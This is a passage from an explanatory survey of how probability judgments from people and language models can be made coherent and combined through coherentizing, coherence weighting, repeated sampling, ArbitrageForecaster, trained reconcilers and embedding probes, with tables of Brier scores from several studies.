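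Half of the analysts had just been trained in the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH), a technique that American and British intelligence handbooks recommend for reducing bias. The analyst makes a table with a column for each hypothesis and a row for each piece of evidence, then rates how well each piece of evidence fits each hypothesis, from −2 to 2. Only the negative ratings count, and the most likely hypothesis is taken to be the one whose negative total is closest to zero. A hypothesis rated 2, 2, 2, 2 and −2 therefore loses to one rated 0, 0, 1, 0 and −1, even though most of the evidence supports the first. The other 25 analysts worked however they liked.

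ACH did not improve the analysts' probabilities. Their four probabilities should have added up to 1, but the average total was 1.77 in the ACH group and 1.54 in the other. The average gap between the stated and correct probabilities (the mean absolute error) was 0.26 with ACH and 0.21 without. Neither difference was statistically significant, so the experiment doesn't establish that ACH does harm. The ACH group was much better at rating how informative each trait was. Their ratings had an average correlation of 0.68 with the traits' actual usefulness, compared with 0.17 in the other group. But they didn't use this knowledge to produce better probabilities, perhaps because ACH's rule for adding up the evidence is so crude.

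Arithmetic did far more for the analysts than ACH did:

| Probabilities for the four tribes | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|
| Random numbers | 0.33 |
| Random numbers, coherentized | 0.21 |
| Analysts, as stated | 0.23 |
| Analysts, coherentized | 0.15 |
| 0.25 for every tribe | 0.135 |
| Analysts, coherentized and averaged over all 50 | 0.09 |

Coherentizing removed 35% of the error, and averaging brought the total reduction to 61%. Averaging alone could not have achieved this because the analysts' four probabilities added up to about 1.66 on average. Their plain average would have exceeded the correct probabilities by 0.66 in total, an average error of at least 0.16 per tribe. Coherentizing removes this shared excess, and averaging then cancels some of the errors that differ between analysts. Groups of three were enough to get much of the benefit of averaging.

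These gains look less impressive beside the entry for 0.25, which follows directly from the correct answers. Someone who ignored the evidence and gave each of the four tribes a probability of 0.25 would have been more accurate than the typical analyst, even after the analyst's judgments were coherentized. Mandel and colleagues also found that averaging reduced the error of random numbers about as much as that of the analysts' judgments, since both averages end up nearer the middle. However, averaging the analysts' judgments also brought the order of the four tribes closer to the correct one, which averaging random numbers never did, so the analysts had learned something from the evidence.

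Weighting the analysts by coherence, using the exponential function with β = 5, produced a slightly less accurate average than weighting them equally. Mandel and colleagues suggest that coherentizing the judgments had already achieved most of the possible gain in accuracy. All the analysts had the same complete information, so weighting could not favor those who knew more.

Coherence was also a poor guide to skill in this task, because the test checked only whether four numbers added up to 1, not how well the analyst read the evidence. An analyst who gave 0.5 to every tribe would have had an ι of 0.5 and a weight of 0.08, so their answers would have been nearly discarded. Yet coherentizing turns those answers into 0.25 for every tribe, which is closer to the truth than the average analyst's answers.

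### Who was first on the moon

Weighting can improve accuracy more when people differ in what they know. Karvetski and colleagues asked 58 psychology students to give probabilities for four statements on each of 60 general-knowledge topics. For example, the statements on one topic were that Neil Armstrong was the first man on the moon, that he was not, that Buzz Aldrin was, and that one of the two was. Coherentizing and weighting together improved accuracy by up to 30% over a plain average of the students' answers.

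Collins and colleagues later reanalysed the data to isolate the effect of the weights. They coherentized all the answers before comparing weighted with equal averages. They also scored the averages by absolute error, which equal averaging cannot improve for questions like these. If a statement is true and two students give it 0.9 and 0.5, their errors average 0.3, and their average answer, 0.7, has the same error. Under the Brier score, averaging would have reduced the error from 0.13 to 0.09. Any remaining gain therefore came from weighting. Collins and colleagues drew random groups of up to 100 students, 1,000 times over, and found that weighting reduced the error by as much as 21.4%.

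That figure is the best result from many combinations of group size, function and β. All 1,000 repetitions also drew on the same few students. A group of 100 picked from 30 people includes each of them about three times, so the repetitions show how reliable the method is for these students but give little evidence about other people.

Coherence weighting worked better when related statements were spaced out. Thirty of the students saw the related statements separated by all the other topics, and 28 saw them one after another. Even in groups of two, coherence weighting beat equal weighting in more than 82% of the samples when the statements were spaced out, compared with more than 59% when they came together.

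Spacing related questions apart makes it harder to be coherent, but Collins and colleagues explain that it also makes coherence more informative. A student who sees the moon questions in a row can make the numbers add up without knowing the answer. If dozens of other questions come in between, a student who guesses will probably have forgotten the earlier guess by the next moon question. A student who knows that it was Armstrong will give a probability of 1 to Armstrong, 0 to Aldrin and 1 to either of them, whatever the order of the questions. An organizer who plans to weight judges by coherence should therefore keep related questions apart, even though grouping them would produce more coherent answers.

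The same explanation suggests that coherence on one topic should reveal little about knowledge of another, and Collins and colleagues found just that. When they weighted each student by coherence on the other 59 topics, the gains were small and erratic with spaced questions and almost absent with grouped ones. Using scores from one short coherence test to weight people on every later question is therefore unlikely to help much, at least on matters of fact.

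### Turtle Island

Weighting seemed to do even better on a different kind of problem. Collins and colleagues also reanalysed four experiments in which 2,858 people answered questions about an imaginary island with two species of turtle that look the same but carry the forms of certain genes at different rates. Half of the participants learned how common each species was and how common each gene form was within it. They had to work out how common the gene forms were overall, and how likely a turtle with a given form was to belong to each species. The other half had to reason in the opposite direction.

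Suppose 70% of the turtles belong to one species, and 80% of that species and 30% of the other carry a certain form of a gene. The share of all turtles that carry it is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.65, and the chance that a carrier belongs to the first species is 0.56/0.65 = 0.86. These calculations multiply probabilities, so the coherent set is curved and the guarantee for projection no longer holds, but a standard optimization program could still measure each participant's incoherence. Participants could err in both directions, unlike on the moon questions, so equal averaging also reduced the error. Weighting reduced it by up to a further 38.0%.

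The Turtle Island and Zuma problems both gave participants all the information they needed, but weighting helped only on Turtle Island, probably because coherence required more there. In Zuma the answers only had to add up to 1, whereas on Turtle Island they had to satisfy Bayes' rule, and for anyone who starts from the given figures, the only coherent answer is the correct one. Weighting by coherence therefore favored the people who had solved the problem. Collins and colleagues call this the causal route from coherence to accuracy, and they call the moon case, where coherence is only a symptom of knowledge, the diagnostic route. People who understand Bayes' rule can also apply it to other calculations, so weights based on a participant's other answers were more useful here than in general knowledge, though still much less useful than weights based on the answers being weighted.

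The 38% figure therefore says little about forecasting, where nobody supplies the right figures to start from.

### Coherent but wrong

Strong weighting sometimes backfired even on Turtle Island. With β = 100, the error for participants who started from the species' shares rose slightly as groups grew from 25 to 100 judges. Collins and colleagues traced this to four people who answered 0.5 to everything. Their answers obeyed the rules, since 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5, but missed the correct values by about 0.25 on average. Larger groups were more likely to include one of these people, and strong weighting then gave that person a great deal of influence.

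Organizers can look for people who answer 0.5 throughout, although some of them may be honestly reporting their ignorance. Confident mistakes are harder to catch. Someone who is sure that Aldrin was the first man on the moon will give 0 to Armstrong, 1 to Aldrin and 1 to "Armstrong or Aldrin". These answers are as coherent as the correct ones, so any weight function based on coherence gives both the same weight. Collins and colleagues suggest asking the same questions again to see whose answers are stable, which should expose guessers but not people who are consistently wrong.

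Early research found no dependable link between coherence and accuracy. Wright and colleagues compared the two in several studies between 1987 and 1994, with judges of varying expertise, and concluded that differences in coherence might not predict accuracy. Collins and colleagues object that these studies were too small to detect a moderate correlation and that they measured incoherence in a way that let opposite errors cancel. A judge whose probabilities added up to 1.2 on one question and 0.8 on another would have counted as coherent. Later studies, including one of forecasts for the 2011 baseball championship, did find correlations, and researchers have since found similar ones across language models.

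Someone who is very incoherent can't be very accurate, so part of such a correlation is mechanical, as it was for the language models Potash tested. That part is no reason to weight judges by coherence, because coherentizing corrects the incoherence anyway. Collins and colleagues coherentized the general-knowledge answers first and still found a gain from weighting, so their results are better evidence that coherent people know more.

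A person might be coherent because they know the answer, take care, or understand probability. Carelessness doesn't seem to explain all incoherence, because incoherence can persist even when people have money at stake (Steyvers and Miller, 2014). Understanding probability is a more likely cause of coherence, as it should make a person similarly coherent from one week to the next. In *Developing and validating a method of coherence-based judgment aggregation*, Ho and Budescu (2020) built a test of coherence and gave it to the same people twice, a week apart. The correlations between the two sets of scores were between 0.66 and 0.76, which suggests a fairly stable skill. But understanding probability helps only with questions that call for it, and not with recalling facts such as who walked on the moon.

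### Forecasts of real events

Forecasting an election differs from both kinds of task. No one knows the result yet, so forecasters can't be coherent simply by knowing it, and they can't calculate it from given figures. But some may know more about the candidates than others, and they all have to combine what they know according to the rules of probability. Both routes could therefore still operate, but more weakly.

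The largest test used nearly half a million probability forecasts of the 2008 US presidential election from about 16,000 people, or about 30 per person. Different people answered different questions, many of them about combinations of events. In *Aggregating Large Sets of Probabilistic Forecasts by Weighted Coherent Adjustment*, Wang and colleagues combined these forecasts into coherent lists by projection, weighting each judge by credibility. They measured credibility in two ways, by the judge's incoherence and by how far the judge's answers deviated from the consensus. The weighted lists were significantly more accurate than an unweighted coherent list. Because the unweighted list also combined all the judges, the improvement came from the weights.

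This is good evidence that weighting can improve on a large crowd's forecasts, but the number of people makes it look stronger than it is. A single election settled all the questions, and results in different states tend to go the same way. If the more coherent judges happened to favour Barack Obama, they would have done well on many questions without any deeper knowledge. Ruling this out would require repeating the test over several elections. *Improving Aggregated Forecasts of Probability* reports that Wang and colleagues also improved the forecasts from the same data by compensating for a general bias in people's probabilities, and by adding fixed constraints that the final list had to satisfy.

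*Improving Accuracy by Coherence Weighting of Direct and Ratio Probability Judgments* (Fan, Budescu and colleagues, 2019) compared two ways of asking people for probabilities, using both real forecasts and events whose probabilities were known. In the direct method, people state each probability. In the ratio method, they say how many times more likely one event is than another, and the researchers calculate the probabilities from their answers. For instance, if exactly one of three events must happen, and someone says the first is twice as likely as the second and three times as likely as the third, the probabilities are 0.55, 0.27 and 0.18. Ratio judgments can also be incoherent. The same person might say that the second event is twice as likely as the third, when their other two answers imply that it is only 1.5 times as likely.

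Coherentizing improved accuracy in every comparison. More coherent judges also tended to be more accurate, so giving them more weight could improve accuracy further. How much it helped depended on how the researchers asked the questions and which weights they used. Weighting helped more on the questions used to compute the weights than on unrelated ones. Collins and colleagues likewise got weak results when they weighted students by their coherence on other topics.

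The best sign that coherence reflects some general forecasting ability comes from superforecasters, the 2% of participants with the most accurate forecasts in a large geopolitical tournament. Mellers, Baker and colleagues (2017), in *How generalizable is good judgment?*, found that superforecasters were also more coherent than other forecasters on unrelated tasks. But this does not make coherence a good way to find superforecasters, because they are so rare. Suppose 80% of them and 30% of everyone else pass a coherence test. Out of 1,000 people, 16 of the 20 superforecasters would pass, along with 294 others, so only about one in 19 people who passed would be a superforecaster.

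An organizer who weights forecasters by coherence should probably use mild weights. On the general-knowledge questions, the strongest weights gave the best results because they favoured students who were both coherent and certain, and those students were usually right, but certainty about a future event is more often a mistake. Collins and colleagues prefer the exponential function partly because it allows mild weights. They also found that using more than about ten judges usually added little, and that stronger weights, even where they reduced the average error, made it less certain that a given group would beat the equally weighted average of its own judgments.

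## Correcting a language model's forecasts after they are given

Some repairs are practical with language models but not with people. An organizer can ask a model the same question ten times without showing it its earlier answers, or have it forecast several invented variants of the question. The model can also write out its reasons each time, and a second model can use them all to produce a final probability. These methods almost always make forecasts more coherent, but not all of them improve accuracy.

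### Asking the same question again

The simplest correction is to ask a question several times and average the answers. The coherent set is convex, so the average of several lists of probabilities is never further from it than the lists are on average. How much closer it gets depends on how much the answers vary. When Andrews and Sarkar averaged up to five answers from GPT-OSS-120B to each of their questions about stock returns, the guaranteed betting profit fell only modestly. The model had given the same answer all five times in 95% of cases, so most of the incoherence was persistent rather than noise that averaging could cancel. But they repeated each question word for word, and different wordings might have produced more variation.

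This experiment measured only coherence, but a short calculation shows that averaging can't have improved accuracy much either. Suppose a model's answers to one question scatter around a mean m with variance σ², and the outcome y is 1 or 0. The expected squared error of a single answer is (m − y)² + σ². For the average of n independent answers, it is (m − y)² + σ²/n. Averaging therefore lowers the expected Brier score, whatever happens, by

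σ²(1 − 1/n).

If the answers never vary, the gain is zero. Averaging also leaves the first term unchanged, so it does not correct a model whose answers scatter around the wrong value.

Forecasts from models that search the web can vary more, because each run may find different articles. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes a system that makes ten independent forecasts for every question. On 498 questions from ForecastBench, a public test of yes-or-no forecasts of real events, a single run had a Brier score of 0.1182 and the average of ten runs had 0.1140. By the formula above, individual runs typically differed from their mean by about 0.07. On another set of questions, most of the improvement came from the first five runs. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026), taking the median of five answers lowered one forecaster's score by a similar amount, from 0.1655 to 0.1610.

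The same arithmetic applies to averaging different models, so it helps only if they disagree. In *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026), seven models forecast 104 football matches. Their average beat the typical model by only 0.0047, because their forecasts were so alike. (The models' own scores ranged from 0.506 to 0.546, higher than usual because each match has three possible results.)

Instead of averaging the ten forecasts, one can have a model combine them. *AIA Forecaster* compares several ways of doing this:

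| Final forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| A model picks the best of the ten | 0.1191 |
| One of the ten at random | 0.1182 |
| A model reads the ten and writes its own | 0.1168 |
| Plain average | 0.1140 |
| A model searches for evidence where the ten disagree | 0.1125 |

Only the last method beat the plain average. The model looks for points on which the ten runs disagree, such as how often similar events have happened, and runs new searches to settle them. Its revised forecast replaces the average only if the model reports high confidence in the change. The method's small lead probably comes from the extra evidence, since models that only judged the existing forecasts did worse than the average.

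### Asking related questions together

Showing a model related questions together often removes contradictions that repetition can't, namely those the model produces every time. When Andrews and Sarkar listed all 14 events about a stock's next-day return in one query, rounding could explain all the remaining incoherence. When they asked two questions at a time, pairing each event with its opposite made the forecasts more coherent than asking separately, but pairing events with a looser logical connection made them less coherent. The benefit therefore comes from seeing closely related questions, not from having more questions in the prompt.

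Filbry and colleagues found the same effect with ForecastBench questions. They tested the partition, nesting and paraphrase rules, using ten groups of questions for each. When they asked the questions in separate conversations, more than half of the groups allowed a Dutch book for almost every combination of model and rule. When they asked them in one conversation, the share fell to 10% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one group in 30 for Gemma 4 31B, Google's smaller open-weight model.

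The answer format alone can also produce coherence. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) tested a model that returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers. When asked separate yes-or-no questions about three outcomes, exactly one of which had to be true, the model gave probabilities that added up to 1.14 on average, instead of 1. A single multiple-choice question avoids this because the format makes the probabilities add up to 1, whatever the model knows about the subject.

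Neither Andrews and Sarkar nor Filbry and colleagues compared the joint answers with what happened, so their experiments don't show whether asking questions together improves accuracy. Coherence is also much easier to achieve this way. A model that sees all 14 stock events only has to choose four probabilities, one for each range of returns, and can add these to get the other ten. Its answers would be coherent even if it guessed 0.25 for every range. The students who saw the moon questions in a row had the same advantage, so their coherence was weaker evidence of what they knew.

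The guarantee that projection improves the Brier score does not apply either, because a model that answers again can move to any coherent list, not just the nearest one. Suppose a model gives 0.7 to rain and 0.5 to no rain in separate conversations, but 0.9 and 0.1 when asked about both together. If the day stays dry, its Brier score worsens from 0.37 to 0.81.

### ArbitrageForecaster

In 2024, Paleka and colleagues tried to turn their betting measure into a correction. A bettor who exploits incoherent prices moves them until they are coherent, so the final prices can serve as revised forecasts. Their program, ArbitrageForecaster, works like this:

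1. It asks the model for the probability of the original question.
2. It writes one or more logically related questions, such as the opposite or a paraphrase.
3. It asks the model each of these separately.
4. It computes the coherent prices that give the bettor the largest guaranteed profit.
5. It returns the price for the original question and discards the others.

To apply several checks, the program repeats steps 2 to 4 for each one. It gives the revised forecast more weight each time, because that forecast already reflects several answers.

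The program's answers can still fail the check it uses. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.5 to a question, 0.6 to a paraphrase of it, and 0.7 to a paraphrase of the paraphrase. The program makes the answers to two versions of a question coherent by averaging their probabilities in log-odds. If a user asks the original question, the program combines 0.5 and 0.6 and returns 0.55. If the user asks the first paraphrase, the program writes a new paraphrase, combines 0.6 and 0.7, and returns 0.65. The two answers still differ by 0.10 because the program repaired a different pair each time.

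Negating a question causes less trouble, because negating it again gives nearly the original question. The program repairs almost the same pair of forecasts whether the user asks about rain or about no rain, so its answers to the two questions add up to about 1.

Running the procedure again on the program's own answers also helps. After two rounds, the forecast for the original question combines the answers to all three wordings, with weights of a quarter, a half and a quarter, and comes to 0.60. After many rounds, the forecasts for neighbouring wordings draw on almost the same answers and so converge, provided that the model's answers to further paraphrases stabilise. But one round with all ten checks takes 49 model calls, and every further round multiplies that number by 49. Paleka and colleagues estimated that even with the cheap model GPT-4o-mini, each question would cost about $0.02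 for one round and $2,500 for four.

They therefore tested only a few checks. The table shows the average betting profit after four rounds on questions from news articles. A lower profit means more consistent forecasts. The last row gives the Brier scores.

| Measured on | GPT-4o-mini alone | Corrected with opposites | With paraphrases | With both | With expected evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
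| Negation | 0.036 | 0.004 | 0.024 | 0.003 | 0.025 |
| Paraphrase | 0.013 | 0.005 | 0.002 | 0.001 | 0.005 |
| Expected evidence | 0.015 | 0.007 | 0.012 | 0.005 | 0.007 |
| And | 0.006 | 0.035 | 0.004 | 0.012 | 0.001 |
| Conditional | 0.062 | 0.131 | 0.071 | 0.077 | 0.040 |
| All ten checks | 0.030 | 0.046 | 0.026 | 0.031 | 0.017 |
| Brier score | 0.185 | 0.201 | 0.175 | 0.202 | 0.173 |

Every version became more consistent on the checks it used, but the effect on other checks was unpredictable. Correcting with opposites doubled violations of the conditional check and made violations of the "and" check almost six times as large. Accuracy improved in two versions and got worse in the other two, so Paleka and colleagues concluded there was no reliable gain.

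Correcting with opposites made the forecasts less accurate, even though moving to the bettor's prices always improves the combined logarithmic score for a question and its opposite. That guarantee doesn't cover the forecast for the question alone, which is all ArbitrageForecaster returns. If the model is worse at forecasting negated questions, the correction carries some of their error over to the original. A paraphrase should be about as easy to forecast as the original, so combining the two works much like averaging repeated answers.

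The version with expected evidence had the best Brier score and improved on every check in the table. Paleka and colleagues had expected it to help on all measures, because asking how likely the event is if some other event does or does not happen adds considerations to the forecast, but they did not consider the evidence clear.

### Training a model to reconcile forecasts

ArbitrageForecaster uses only the numbers, so it can't determine which of two conflicting forecasts has better support. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur, Raghavan and Shah argue that the forecaster's written reasoning can supply this information. In the election example, the 0.40 might be based on the candidate's position within the party, and the 0.50 on the economy and the polls. Projection moves both numbers to 0.45 regardless of the reasoning. Someone who reads both arguments could decide that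 one is stronger, or use all the evidence to make a new forecast.

Their method starts by building a cluster of questions around each original one. Claude Opus 4.7, a model from Anthropic, writes three kinds of related questions:

- the opposite of the original
- alternatives to the original, such that exactly one of the whole set must come true
- a chain of events in which each implies the next

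Another model call rejects questions that don't have the intended relation. Yuan and colleagues checked 50 accepted groups of each kind by hand and found no mistakes, so the error rate for each kind is below 6% with 95% confidence. The average cluster has about seven questions, including the original.

OpenAI's GPT-5.1, released in November 2025, then forecasts every question separately. It searches for articles published before the forecast date, with prediction-market sites blocked. For each question, it returns a probability, a short explanation, and lists of factors for and against.

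Finally, a smaller open-weight model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, revises the forecasts. For each question, this reconciler reads the questions, probabilities and reasoning of the whole cluster and then answers yes or no. The revised forecast comes from the probabilities that the reconciler assigns to those two words:

revised forecast = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no)).

Because the reconciler produces each forecast separately, nothing forces them to be coherent. Yuan and colleagues instead fine-tuned the reconciler, which means that they adjusted it by further training. Their training minimized a loss with three parts:

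loss = 0.33 × accuracy + 0.34 × proximity + 0.33 × consistency.

The accuracy part is the Brier score on the original questions. It leaves out the invented questions because the researchers did not collect outcomes for them. The proximity part is the average squared difference between the revised forecasts and GPT-5.1's, over all the questions. The consistency part averages the violations of the three relations. For opposites and alternatives, the violation is the squared difference between the sum of the forecasts and 1. For chains, it is the average amount by which the forecasts for neighbouring events are in the wrong order, multiplied by five.

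Suppose GPT-5.1 gives probabilities of 0.7 to rain, the original question, and 0.5 to no rain. If the reconciler changes nothing and it rains, the accuracy part is 0.09, the proximity part is 0 and the consistency part is 0.04, for a loss of 0.043. If it changes the forecasts to 0.75 and 0.30, the three parts become 0.063, 0.021 and 0.0025, and the loss falls to 0.029. If it doesn't rain, the same change raises the loss from 0.175 to 0.194. Over many questions, the reconciler can learn which sorts of reasoning tend to be right. It can learn this only from the accuracy part, because the other two don't depend on the outcome.

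All the original questions came from ForecastBench. Yuan and colleagues split them by date:

| Set | Questions released | Resolved before |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 2 March 2025 to 15 February 2026 | 1 March 2026 |
| Validation (choosing the final version) | 1 March to 26 April 2026 | 10 May 2026 |
| Test | 10 May to 5 July 2026 | – |

The test questions appeared after the Qwen model was released and after GPT-5.1's training data ended, so neither model could have memorized the outcomes. The test set had 243 questions from prediction markets and 1,344 from datasets such as economic statistics and share prices. Each group made up half of the final score, so one market question counted as much as about 5.5 dataset questions.

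### How the reconciler compares with simpler methods

The reconciler lowered the Brier score from 0.1517 to 0.1375, averaged over three training runs. The improvement was 11.1% on market questions and 7.7% on dataset questions. The table compares the reconciler with five simpler methods. All figures in the table are changes from GPT-5.1's original forecasts, and negative ones are improvements. The third column covers opposites and alternatives, whose probabilities should add up to 1.

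| Method | Brier score | Violations in totals | Violations in chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained reconciler | −9.3% | −86.1% | −82.5% |
| Average of ten runs | −6.6% | −41.5% | −53.5% |
| Projection | −2.8% | −100% | −100% |
| Shrinking towards the cluster's mean | −0.9% | −2.8% | −23.7% |
| Pushing forecasts away from 0.5 | +1.7% | +27.8% | +5.3% |
| GPT-5.1 reconciles the numbers | +4.0% | −100% | −100% |

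The reconciler's forecasts are less coherent than the percentages suggest, because the errors in the totals are squared. Before the correction, the probabilities of a set of alternatives should have added up to 1 but were typically off by 0.47. Afterwards, they were still off by 0.15.

Averaging ten runs was the best of the simpler methods. Its gain in accuracy implies that GPT-5.1's forecasts typically varied by about 0.11 from run to run, unlike the nearly constant answers in the stock test. Averaging cut the squared violations by 76% for opposites but by only 21% for alternatives. If the runs were independent, averaging removed nine tenths of the noise variance, so noise accounted for about 85% of the original squared violations for opposites but only about a quarter for alternatives. In that case, even averaging unlimited runs would leave the totals for alternatives typically wrong by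 about 0.41.

Projection made the forecasts perfectly coherent but improved accuracy much less than averaging did. This is partly because GPT-5.1 was worse at forecasting the opposites, with a Brier score of 0.176 compared with 0.152 on the original questions. Projecting only these pairs would have given both the originals and the opposites a score of about 0.152, which would not have helped in the comparison because it includes only the original questions. The 2.8% gain therefore probably came from the alternatives and chains. ArbitrageForecaster may have lost accuracy with opposites for the same reason, although it used a different model.

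Shrinking moves each forecast towards the average of its cluster, and moves it further if GPT-5.1's repeated answers varied a lot. It helped little, perhaps because a cluster contains events with very different probabilities, including an event and its opposite. Yuan and colleagues tried three other versions of shrinking, and the best improved the Brier score by only 1.6%.

Platt scaling multiplies the log-odds of each forecast by a constant, here √3. This pushes forecasts away from 0.5 and is meant to correct excessive caution. In *AIA Forecaster*, it improved the Brier score from 0.1140 to 0.1076. It may have helped because those forecasts were averages of several runs, and averaging tends to pull forecasts towards 0.5, whereas Yuan and colleagues applied it to single runs. Platt scaling can also make contradictions larger. For example, it turns forecasts of 0.7 for rain and 0.5 for no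 rain into 0.81 and 0.50, so the total rises from 1.20 to 1.31.

The last row of the table is the most direct evidence that forecasts can become more coherent but less accurate. GPT-5.1 received all the questions in a cluster, its own first forecasts and a list of the rules, but not its earlier reasoning. Its instructions were to satisfy every rule and to choose the numbers that best reflected its judgment. The revised forecasts obeyed every rule, so they would have earned a perfect score on a test of coherence alone, but their Brier score was 4.0% worse than that of the original, contradictory forecasts. Yuan and colleagues did not report whether this difference was statistically significant, but the revised forecasts were significantly less accurate than the trained reconciler's.

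### What makes the forecasts more accurate

Yuan and colleagues removed or replaced parts of their method one at a time to find out which ones mattered. The p-value in the last column is the probability of a difference in Brier score from the full method at least as large as the one observed, if the two versions were equally accurate.

| Version | Brier score | Violations in totals | Violations in chains | p-value |
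|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | −9.3% | −86.1% | −82.5% | – |
| No consistency part in the loss | −9.7% | −51.7% | −37.4% | 0.70 |
| Ten runs of the same question instead of related questions | −8.9% | −57.8% | −49.8% | 0.78 |
| Untrained GPT-5.1 as reconciler | −5.8% | −18.3% | −2.2% | 0.17 |
| No reasoning, only questions and probabilities | −2.7% | −81.7% | −79.4% | 0.0002 |

The reasoning matters most for accuracy. Without it, the reconciler still learned to produce fairly coherent forecasts, but they were no more accurate than those from projection. It could detect that two numbers conflicted but had little information about which one to change.

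By contrast, leaving out the consistency part of the loss made the forecasts much less coherent but no less accurate. Violations still fell by between a third and a half, even though nothing in the training rewarded coherence directly. The true probabilities are coherent, so forecasts that move closer to them should tend to contradict each other less.

Accuracy improved nearly as much when the reconciler read ten runs of the same question, each with its own reasoning, instead of the related questions. In both versions, the reconciler receives evidence from several separate searches about the same event or closely related ones. This evidence may explain the gain, whether or not the questions are logically related.

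These experiments can't rule out another explanation. The reconciler trained on a year of questions with known outcomes, so it may have learned GPT-5.1's habitual mistakes and be able to correct them from a single piece of reasoning. Testing this would require a reconciler that reads only one run of one question, and Yuan and colleagues did not report one.

Reading the reasoning behind forecasts seems to help an untrained model correct them too. GPT-5.1 improved the Brier score by 5.8% when it read the reasoning and worsened it by 4.0% when it saw only the numbers. However, the two cases differed in more than the reasoning, because GPT-5.1 revised each question separately in the first and the whole cluster at once, under explicit rules, in the second. Training a smaller model improved accuracy further, but that difference could be due to chance.

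Yuan and colleagues claim that no alternative they tested matches their method's gains in both consistency and accuracy. Their results support this, since the two methods that achieved perfect coherence were significantly less accurate, and the average of ten runs was significantly less coherent. The claim would not hold for accuracy alone. Their method beat the ten-run average by 0.0042 on the Brier score (p = 0.21), a gap that would be unsurprising if the two were equally accurate. Even this p-value may be too low, because the significance test treats the questions as independent, though many ask about the same quantity on different dates.

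Someone who only wants a more accurate answer to a single question could therefore reasonably average ten runs, which requires no training, no invented questions and no second model. The reconciler needs only about seven GPT-5.1 forecasts per question, but someone has to build the clusters and train it first. It is easier to justify when the user needs several related forecasts to be consistent with each other. But it works on one cluster at a time, so forecasts from separate clusters could still give two rival candidates a 0.6 chance of winning each. Yuan and colleagues say that cost and running time kept them from applying the method to large numbers of related forecasts.

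They also did not report the result of averaging ten runs of every question in a cluster and then projecting the averages. This would make the forecasts perfectly coherent, and the total squared error over the cluster could not be higher than that of the averages alone. The error on the original question could still rise, as it can with any projection. Projecting the reconciler's own forecasts would also remove the contradictions that remain after training.

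## Training for coherence and reading probabilities from inside the model

Averaging, projection and reconciliation all start from the probabilities in a model's written answers. The model's internal calculations may contain better probabilities, and some researchers have tried to read them directly. Others train the model so that its answers need less repair.

### Probabilities in a model's embeddings

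A language model turns each token (a word or piece of a word) into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, and revises that list in each of its layers. Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025) looked for probabilities in these embeddings in *Recovering Event Probabilities from Large Language Model Embeddings via Axiomatic Constraints*. They gave Gemma-2-9b-instruct, a small open-weight model from Google, 1,728 questions about dice, such as the probability of rolling a 5 on a six-sided die. They also asked for the probability that each event would not happen, such as the probability of rolling any number other than 5. For every question, they saved the final layer's embedding of the last token, which the model uses to compute the first token of its answer.

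An embedding contains thousands of numbers, and most of what it encodes is unrelated to probability. Zhu and colleagues therefore trained a variational autoencoder, which consists of two neural networks. The encoder compresses an embedding into ten numbers, called latent variables, and the decoder rebuilds the embedding from them. The encoder gives each latent variable a mean and a spread, and training penalizes departures from a normal distribution centred on zero.

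To impose the rule that P(A) + P(not A) = 1, they used log-odds. An event and its opposite have the same log-odds with opposite signs. For example, probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25 have log-odds of 1.1 and −1.1. The training alternated between two tasks:

1. Encode a question's embedding and rebuild it from the ten latent variables.
2. Encode the embedding, reverse the sign of the first latent variable, keep the other nine, and produce the embedding of the opposite question.

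To do well at both tasks, the networks have to put what distinguishes a question from its opposite into the first variable, z. What the two questions share, such as the number of rolls, goes into the other nine. Zhu and colleagues then read z as log-odds, which, apart from a scaling factor, gives

P = eᶻ / (1 + eᶻ).

Training changes only the encoder and decoder, not Gemma, and uses neither the true probabilities nor Gemma's stated ones. The recovered probabilities can still be incoherent, because the encoder processes a question and its opposite separately and may not give them exactly opposite values of z.

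The training also can't determine which sign of z means "likely", because reversing z in both networks would work equally well. When Zhu and colleagues used embeddings from roughly the first 25 of Gemma's 42 layers, the recovered probabilities correlated negatively with the true ones. A user therefore needs at least a few events of known probability to tell P from 1 − P.

### More coherent but no more accurate

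The test used 480 new questions about other combinations of dice, such as six rolls of a six-sided die. In the table, incoherence is the average gap between 1 and the sum of the two probabilities, and error is the mean squared difference from the true probability.

| Probabilities | Incoherence | Correlation with truth | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated by Gemma | 0.137 | 0.73 | 0.093 |
| Stated, each pair divided by its sum | 0.002 | 0.71 | 0.101 |
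| Recovered from embeddings | 0.038 | 0.73 | 0.101 |
| Recovered without the sign-reversal task | 0.346 | 0.72 | 0.114 |
| Stated together, after reasoning | about 0 | 0.81 | 0.07 |

The recovered probabilities were much more coherent than the stated ones, and the fourth row shows that this depended on the sign-reversal task. But they were no more accurate, and dividing each stated pair by its sum did just as well. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a model loses critical information when it puts a probability into words. Their results support this for coherence but not for accuracy. With a second model, Llama-3.1-8b-instruct, incoherence fell from 0.24 to 0.07 while the error rose from 0.097 to 0.113.

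Projection by squared distance would probably have beaten both methods. For an event and its opposite, it lowers the error by exactly a quarter of the average squared gap. The confidence interval Zhu and colleagues report for the gap implies an average squared gap of about 0.057, so projection would have reduced the error from 0.093 to about 0.078. Asking both questions together and letting Gemma reason worked even better.

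Dice are also an unusually easy subject. Their probabilities are known, so accuracy can be measured, but the wording of a question about dice can roughly reveal the answer. In the training questions, any exact result has a probability of at most 1/3, so its opposite has a probability of at least 2/3. A variable that only detected the words "other than" would therefore correlate with the true probability. Questions about elections and share prices offer no such clue, and no one has tried the method on them. Zhu and colleagues also tested only opposites. Conjunctions would be harder because the probability of "A and B" is not a simple function of the probabilities of A and B. The researchers did not edit the latent variable to see whether Gemma's answer changes, so it is unclear whether Gemma uses this information when it states a probability.

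### Training for accurate forecasts

Training a model to forecast accurately should also make it more coherent, since the true probabilities are coherent. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model from Alibaba, to forecast, producing OpenForecaster-8B. They had language models write roughly 52,000 questions from news articles, such as who would become prime minister of Ukraine by a certain date, and added 2,000 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus.

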